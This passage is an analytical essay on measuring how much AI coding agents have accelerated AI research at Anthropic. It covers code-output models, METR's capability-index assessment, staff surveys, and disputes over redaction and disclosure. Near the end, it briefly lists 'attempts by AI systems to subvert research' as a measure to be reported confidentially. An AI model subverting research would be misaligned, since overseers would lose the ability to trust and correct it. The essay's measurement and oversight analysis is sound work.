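where *M* is the rise in code output. The bracket is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4, and eight happens to be very close to that. If output reached 20 times the old level, the same range of σ would give an uplift of anywhere from 3.4 to 6.0. Output may be well on its way there, since Kwa's rough exponential fit puts it above tenfold by the end of June 2026.

A laboratory could settle the question by measuring how its researchers spend their time. If they still spend half of it coding, σ is close to 1. The automated time tracking that Chan and colleagues propose would be enough.

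Kwa then rules out very low values of σ, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast or to take up almost none of the working week. If σ were 0, total code could not even triple, let alone rise eightfold. But this argument assumes that researchers use their time well. Someone who is sure that code and other work are strong complements could accept the eightfold rise and conclude that Anthropic's staff write too much code.

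Kwa's last refinement assumes that AI speeds up routine, low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, where mistakes do more harm. Suppose coding time was split evenly between the two before AI. Under Kwa's assumptions, an eightfold total then means that low-stakes code is about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift falls to 2.5. For the splits Kwa finds plausible, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

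### How much of the extra code counts

All these figures are calculated as if a line of code from 2026 were worth the same as a line from 2024. With a β of one half, the uplift falls below 2 only if output of code that meets the 2024 standard has grown less than fourfold, which would require more than half of today's lines to be surplus.

Some of them probably are, because AI tends to write more code for the same function. METR's randomized trial of early 2025 included ten developers who completed tasks with and without AI. Their finished pull requests added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95 percent interval 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls the estimate sketchy.

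| Adjustment | Effective rise in code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 8× | 2.8 |
| AI code 1.22 times as long | 6.6× | 2.6 |
| AI code 1.83 times as long | 4.4× | 2.1 |
| AI code 2.57 times as long | 3.1× | 1.8 |

The timing of the rise suggests that longer code isn't the main explanation. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones, so most of the growth from 2.5 to 8 times should be real. But researchers who produce this much code have less time to read it, so it can get longer without anyone objecting. Anthropic could check by having a model delete every line it can from samples of old and new code without breaking the tests, then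 comparing how much each sample shrinks.

Low-value code is harder to quantify. Kwa gives examples from METR of work that nobody would have done by hand, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. In an earlier post, the AI safety group Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce "lots of very low value code" with little effort.

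If people choose their tasks sensibly, such code has a minimum value. When AI makes a task 25 times as fast, an hour spent on it produces what would take 25 hours by hand. If the person could have spent that hour writing important code by hand, the 25 hours' worth of work must be at least as valuable as one hour of writing important code, so each hour's worth has at least 4 percent of the value. Code near that minimum would still add little to research. Kwa estimates that the uplift could fall below 2 if people are more than 20 times as fast on a large amount of code that is only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code.

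People may not divide their time sensibly. Writing code with agents can be fun, and it is often more convenient than thinking about a hard problem. Kwa doesn't estimate how much this matters, but the simple model gives an estimate. If researchers now spend 70 percent of their time coding only because they enjoy it, their other work falls from 50 percent of their time to 30, or 60 percent of its old level. The uplift is then √(8 × 0.6), or 2.2, instead of 2.8.

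The people in the average could also have changed. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If 200 of 1,000 contributors had written almost nothing and then dropped out of the count, average output would rise by about 25 percent without anyone writing more. Kwa considers a large drop in the number of contributors unlikely. If people from outside engineering started to contribute a little code, they would lower the average. A bigger concern may be that the count includes code that doesn't help to train the next model, such as code for a billing page. If product staff gained the most from agents, the figure for research alone would be lower than the overall average.

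These objections are more serious in combination. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real code output rose only about 2.5 times. In the simple model, that would mean an uplift of 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which people the average covers.

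Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but there are reasons to go higher as well as lower. For example, if AI makes other work just 1.3 times as fast, the unadjusted estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Rush's combination of modest errors seems at least as plausible as any single large error, so a safer estimate of the uplift from coding agents in the second quarter of 2026 is between 1.5 and 3.

### Adding compute

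Even a researcher who does everything 2.8 times as fast has to wait for experiments to run. To account for this, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

> research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (change in compute)^0.45

Comparing the laboratory with and without AI on the same chips isolates the effect of AI. The compute term is then 1, and an uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. For the speedup to reach 2, the uplift would have to be 2^(1/0.55), about 3.5. Kwa believes this is why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, even if its researchers were working more than twice as fast.

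Compute also grows. At Kwa's rate of threefold a year, it multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or 1.6, every year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift rose to 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast. AI would account for a factor of 2, just enough to reach a twofold threshold that counts only AI's contribution.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a model's capability depends on training compute as well as on the algorithmic improvements that researchers find. AI can speed up algorithmic improvement without affecting training compute. In the example from Anthropic's policy, where each normally grows threefold a year, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that takes an uplift of 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4. An uplift of 2.83 would make algorithms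 improve 1.77 times as fast and, with compute growth unchanged, overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the uplift. If doubling the overall pace needs algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, the uplift has to be between 4 and 9. Cotra also argues that the uplift has to keep growing, because a laboratory that finds improvements faster uses up the easy ones sooner, and each new one takes more work. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be around 10 after several months of faster progress.

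Others have made very different estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary uplift at about 5. In Redwood's reading, the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress through this route would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Staff were reporting about fourfold uplift at the time, so Anthropic's estimate comes to around 40, which Redwood finds hard to believe.

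| Estimate | Researcher uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---:|
| Kwa, with Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | about 5 |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands its model | about 8 |
| Cotra, when the acceleration began | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, now | about 10 |
| Anthropic, as Redwood reads it | about 40 |

The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because people mean different things by progress. Plausible adjustments for longer and less useful code change the uplift by less than a factor of two, so a laboratory that counted its useful code perfectly would still not know how much faster its models should be improving.

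### Bottlenecks

Greenblatt's formula allows faster researchers to make up for scarce compute to some extent. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, applies when they can't. If a part of the process that takes a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast, then:

> overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose the near-duplicate filter would take 20 working days without AI: 8 for code, 2 for review and 10 for experiments. If agents wrote the code eight times as fast, the total would fall to 13 days, a speedup of 1.5 times. If they wrote it instantly, the total would be 12 days and the speedup would still be only 1.7 times.

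Progress may speed up less than Amdahl's law suggests, because queues can make the slow steps slower. Suppose the laboratory's reviewers can check 100 changes a week and used to receive 80. If agents raise that to 160, then after ten weeks 600 changes are waiting, and a new one waits six weeks for a review that used to take two days.

Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. Its staff also now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

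Anthropic counts only merged code, which has already passed review, so the review queue doesn't reduce the eightfold figure. But reviewers under pressure may start approving code they haven't properly read. The amount of merged code would then rise because review had got worse, and the damage would appear only later, in churn and failed experiments.

Removing one bottleneck can also add work at the next. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a researcher who told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they try far more of them. That is a benefit, but every additional experiment needs chips, and one that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

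### Measuring the models instead

METR's November 2026 assessment started instead with how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing roughly 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, since early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses them to fit the actual results as closely as possible:

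> expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty))]

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Testing some models on both an old benchmark and a harder new one connects the two, which puts all models on a single scale. METR was able to include models that Anthropic had never released, and dated them by when most employees got access.

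AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so the past year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The assumption matters because it determines how many points a gain from, say, 90 to 95 percent on a hard benchmark is worth.

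The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 with the recent internal models. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

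Part of the acceleration may also have been a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at the first Mythos model and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and found that this fit the data quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope. The distinction matters for forecasts because a steeper slope adds extra points every month, while a jump adds them only once.

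METR combined the index with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, which have answers that someone can check, and much useful work has no such answer.

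### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though it judged this rather than calculated it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

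"80 percent of a doubling" could mean 80 percent of the extra progress, which would make AI's factor 1.8, or 80 percent on a multiplicative scale, which would make it 2^0.8, or 1.74. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The overall factor of 2 is more relevant to Anthropic's threshold, because the policy requires AI to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it. Cotra concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July.

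A good rival explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic may have been late in getting the full benefit of reasoning training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. Reasoning models were apparently the cause. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

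Epoch AI's analysis makes this more plausible. On three measures of capability, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI says it can't tell what was responsible, because several things changed within the same few months, including how much compute models use to answer a question.

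This explanation is partly compatible with METR's view, since METR already accepts that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. But growth on the index stayed roughly constant at OpenAI after its own change in pace, so a late switch to reasoning training could also explain Anthropic's speed in October 2026, without any growing contribution from agents. OpenAI's recent record adds some support for this explanation. Its researchers use agents heavily and it had reasoning models early, but the two capability indexes that METR compared with OpenAI's falling pretraining loss have not accelerated in 2026. METR's 80 percent looks too high on the public evidence alone, though METR may have good reasons for it in the evidence it could not publish.

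### The links nobody outside can see

Kwa's speedup of 1.77 is almost identical to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's assessment, but the two figures measure different things. METR's figure describes overall progress in October, including the part that comes from training compute. Under the even split in Anthropic's policy example, an overall factor of 1.7 means that algorithms improved 2.4 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, this would require a researcher uplift of 4.9, whereas Kwa's central estimate for the spring, which counted only the help from coding agents, was about 2.5.

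Better models between spring and autumn could explain some of the difference, and so could AI's help with designing and analysing experiments. METR may also have attributed too much to AI, or the exponents in the formula may be wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so either his estimate from the input side was too low or METR's is too high.

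Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three stages: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort (if compute allows), and more effort produces more capable models. This division helps to show where evidence is missing. If the pace of progress has doubled, at least one stage is stronger than Davidson previously thought. Someone who accepts the doubling but doubts that agents contributed much should conclude that a given amount of effort now improves capability more than it used to.

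Davidson also thinks the result counts against the view that scarce compute strictly limits what faster researchers can achieve. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, especially if some algorithms work only in very large training runs. Davidson's inference also depends on AI having caused the doubling. If reasoning training caused it, the result provides little evidence about how researchers and compute substitute for each other.

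The public can observe AI use and merged code at the start of the process and the index at the end. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress but could not describe them. METR also gave no figures for separate stages of model training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. The figures on AI's part in research and on compute would be useful inputs to models like Kwa's, but none of the three measures connects AI use to a result.

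A laboratory's linked records could help trace some of the steps between more output and faster progress. A laboratory that triples its algorithmic efficiency every year cuts the compute needed for a fixed performance by about 24 percent a quarter. If the changes it adopted this quarter together cut the requirement by 42 percent, its algorithms are improving at twice the usual pace, and the laboratory knows this before it has trained the next large model. It could then use the links to identify which of those changes involved agents, but not to determine how many it would have adopted without agents.

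The exponents are harder to measure. The invented laboratory could give a random half of its 25 teams more compute and compare the two groups' results. By Greenblatt's formula, 20 percent more compute would raise a team's output by about 9 percent, far too little to detect when the margin of error is 20 percentage points. Doubling the compute would raise output by 37 percent, which the trial could probably detect. But the trial couldn't distinguish an exponent of 0.45 from one of 0.3, which would raise output by 23 percent.

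## Checking the estimate against staff surveys and reporting it

A laboratory can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them, which fills some of the gaps in the logs. Researchers know whether an experiment was worth running, whether they would have run it before agents, and whether the idea came from a conversation with a model. But they don't know how the quarter would have gone without AI, and they can't easily see how everyone else's extra experiments affected the queue for chips.

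Chan and colleagues suggest asking about each kind of task separately, for example how many hours a week AI saves on debugging or on reviewing AI output. Comparing teams could show whether safety researchers gain as much as people who work on pretraining. Chan and colleagues also propose a short survey whenever the company makes a major decision, such as launching a training run, in which staff would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation. This would help measure AI's role in the "decide" phase, which barely shows up in token counts.

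Surveys can also reveal what a measurement has missed, as when METR learned that developers in its second trial were holding back tasks. But surveys can miss gains, because researchers may stop thinking of a task as part of their job once agents have taken it over completely.

### Polls at Anthropic and elsewhere

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that their output was about four times what it would be without AI. In October, informal Slack polls gave an average of about 12 times. According to Brinsa, staff voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the company's most capable internal model made their own work, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

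The March figure is a median and the October figure is an average, so comparing them doesn't show that AI's benefit tripled in seven months. A few enthusiasts can raise an average. If seven out of ten people vote for 3 and the other three vote for 33, the median is 3 but the average is 12. Slack also shows who reacted with which emoji, so people may copy their colleagues' votes, and those who get little from AI may not vote at all.

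METR ran a more careful survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked about the *value* of their work in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
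- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The medians for these questions were between 1.4 and 2. On one of the value questions, people estimated 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's own networks, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general, let alone researchers at frontier laboratories. METR removed 10 of the 359 responses because of contradictions and other signs of poor data, but such checks can't catch someone who is consistently wrong. It also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

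METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects its staff were more realistic because they knew about its 2025 trial, in which developers thought they were working faster than they were. They could also have overcorrected.

### What "four times as productive" means

A fourfold gain seems hard to reconcile with METR's judgment that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for most of the increase. Much of the difference comes from what the question meant. When Anthropic first published the fourfold figure, Redwood Research objected that the company hadn't given the question, explained how long people spent answering it, or made clear how far it believed the answer. Redwood listed four things that "productivity uplift" could mean:

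| Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to do everything to make up for losing AI? |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many similar staff would the company need without AI? |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the code, for example, did AI write? |

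The top row describes researcher uplift. Anthropic's poll specified projects that people would have worked on regardless, but someone could still answer by estimating how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff tend to do this, which makes their answers too high.

Suppose a researcher worked 40 hours last week and would have needed 120 hours to do the same tasks without AI. Of those 120 hours, 60 would have gone to important work and 60 to extras worth only a tenth as much per hour, such as an interactive dashboard for results that a simple chart could have shown. The week's output was worth 60 + 6 = 66 hours of important work without AI. The researcher can truthfully say that AI made these tasks three times as fast, but the uplift is only 66/40, or 1.65.

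Even a true fourfold uplift would not make the models improve four times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, it would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Redwood then assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of overall progress and larger training runs for the rest:

> speedup of overall progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

The same calculation turns an uplift of 12 into a speedup of about 3, which would not have surprised METR. So the Slack polls contradict METR's estimate less than they seem to. The votes were also about the newest internal model, and much of its help will show up only in models that Anthropic finishes later.

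Redwood didn't believe the fourfold uplift. Its low-confidence guess was about 1.55x, and Kwa later estimated about 2.5x from the growth in merged code. Redwood would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than a random sample. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity for the company. Managers can see more of a team's results, but they may have to defend what the team spends on agents. A laboratory could ask both groups and publish their answers separately.

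### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticised this evidence in May in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 percent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent, so even if everyone had chosen it, the result would have been weak reassurance.

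The survey's framing may also have encouraged low answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a high-risk capability level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic followed up with the five people who initially gave a different answer. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to report that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent and one didn't answer.

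METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up with only one side can bias a survey even without pressure. Some of the other eleven respondents, whom nobody asked, might also have misread the question.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. It recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording, and either offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let respondents enter any percentage.

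### When the logs and the survey disagree

Suppose the invented laboratory's logs and trials give a research speedup of 1.3, but its researchers report a median gain of 3. The laboratory should convert the two figures to the same unit before looking for errors. In the dashboard example, a threefold gain on current tasks corresponded to an uplift of 1.65, and 1.65^0.55 is about 1.3, so the two figures could both be right.

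The conversion depends on how much the extra work is worth. If an hour of extra work were worth half an hour of other work, instead of a tenth, the uplift would be (60 + 30)/40 = 2.25 and the speedup about 1.6. The survey should therefore ask people what they did last month that they would not have done without AI, and how much it mattered.

If a gap remains, the laboratory can use linked records to check individual answers. It could pick 100 recent experiments at random and ask whoever ran each one, within a week, whether they would have run it without AI and how long it would have taken. If people say a typical data-filter experiment would have taken ten working days without AI, but similar ones took a median of four days before the laboratory had agents, they are probably overestimating the benefit. This comparison is fair to respondents only if the older experiments were about as difficult.

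The survey can also be more accurate than the logs. If a researcher designed an experiment with a model on a personal account, the usage log won't show it. Other benefits may not have contributed to a milestone yet. When the survey gives the lower figure, the counted output may include padding or experiments that nobody valued, or people may be so used to agents that they no longer notice the help.

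An AI model's estimates of time saved are not an independent check on this problem. In its analysis of coding transcripts, METR divided the estimated time a task would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. This is close to the survey question about current work, so extra work inflates the result in the same way.

Averaging 1.3 and 3 would make no sense, because they measure different things. The laboratory should publish both figures, with the conversion and its assumptions. It can also ask the same people the same questions every few months. If they exaggerate by a constant factor, the trend will still be right, but that factor could change if they forget what work was like without AI.

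### What a report should state

A reader needs certain facts to interpret any published figure. For the invented laboratory, they might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Experiments of any size rose 33%; those of at least 10 chip-hours rose 5% |
| Denominator | All 200 researchers, including those who ran no experiments |
| Coverage | All company accounts; no personal accounts |
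| Unlinked share | 20% of experiments could not be traced, down from 40% last quarter |
| Model changes | A new model became available to all staff in week 5 |
| Price changes | Usage in both quarters is priced from the same list |
| Assumptions about cause | Without agents, heavy and light users would have gained equally |
| Range of estimates | Research speedup of 1.1 to 1.6, central estimate 1.3 |
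| Survey | 120 of 200 people responded; median gain of 3 on current tasks; questions attached |
| Withheld | Total compute; it affects the central estimate |

Comparisons between labs can depend heavily on which employees and which agents are counted. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. OpenAI's ratio for mid-August was 3.1. Anthropic's figure seems to cover the whole company and only interactive agents, while OpenAI's covers most agent use in its research organisation, so the gap may not mean that Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily.

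The unlinked share belongs next to the headline figure because better logging alone can raise the share of experiments linked to AI. Noting when a new model was introduced helps readers interpret sudden changes in success rates or token use.

The table should state the assumptions about cause specifically enough for someone to disagree with them. "We controlled for relevant factors" is too vague. If the assumption is specific, a reader who knows that the heavy users also received more chips can work out whether the estimate is too high or too low.

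### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report shows why the range matters. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. A reader could have taken that to mean a speedup of 1.2 times or 1.9 times.

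The private version gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

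METR was right about this. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, and errors in either direction are equally likely, there is a 46 percent chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not close to zero. "Not yet" accurately reported the central estimate but left out how close the decision was.

Publishing the central estimate and its range would have revealed very little about how Anthropic does its research. METR did agree with the report that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

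### What Anthropic withheld

METR had much better access for its October assessment of Anthropic. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions, which removed most of the key evidence, were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

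The reason is plausible for some of the material, such as the details of bottlenecks, which Bot Mutiny lists among the things METR could not describe. A competitor that knew which bottleneck mattered most could work on it first. The wording of a staff survey, or a rounded speedup with its range, seems less likely to help anyone train a better model.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. They can't tell from the table whether they would have drawn the same conclusion, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

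The number of redactions alone is a poor measure of openness. In their October review of a different part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. However, that review relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it had less sensitive material to remove. A statement about redactions should therefore also describe what the reviewers saw and what they asked for but didn't get. METR did some of this in November by disclosing that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

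METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a reason to want more than one evaluator.

### Between secrecy and full release

A laboratory can publish a range or an index instead of exact figures. If it sets last quarter's 3,000 experiments to 100, this quarter's 4,000 become 133, and readers see the growth without the total. However, anyone who learns one total can use the index to calculate the others. The index values also stop being comparable if the laboratory changes what counts as an experiment and doesn't recalculate the older values.

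Waiting six months before publishing would protect some secrets, but it works badly when research is accelerating. If research moves twice as fast, a six-month delay covers what used to be a year's worth of progress.

Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive it would be to disclose each of their proposed measures. They rate staff surveys as having low sensitivity, so companies have little excuse for keeping the questions and results private. Gains in compute efficiency have low to moderate sensitivity, and less if reported as an industry-wide figure. AI's role in major decisions is highly sensitive because it reveals strategy. They want governments to develop confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals, for that measure and for attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the share of spending on compute.

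Such totals protect each company's figure only if enough companies contribute. If four do, each can subtract its own figure to learn the total for its three rivals, and if only two do, each learns the other's exact figure. Still, companies will sometimes take part in a joint exercise, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside the four companies. None of them redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

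These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can stop when the figures become embarrassing. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report. A subpoena could establish what one company knew at one time, but it wouldn't produce comparable figures every quarter. OpenAI supports mandatory disclosure, which could produce such figures if the rules also fixed the definitions and denominators. An auditor with a legal right to the records would also depend less on a company's goodwill than METR does.
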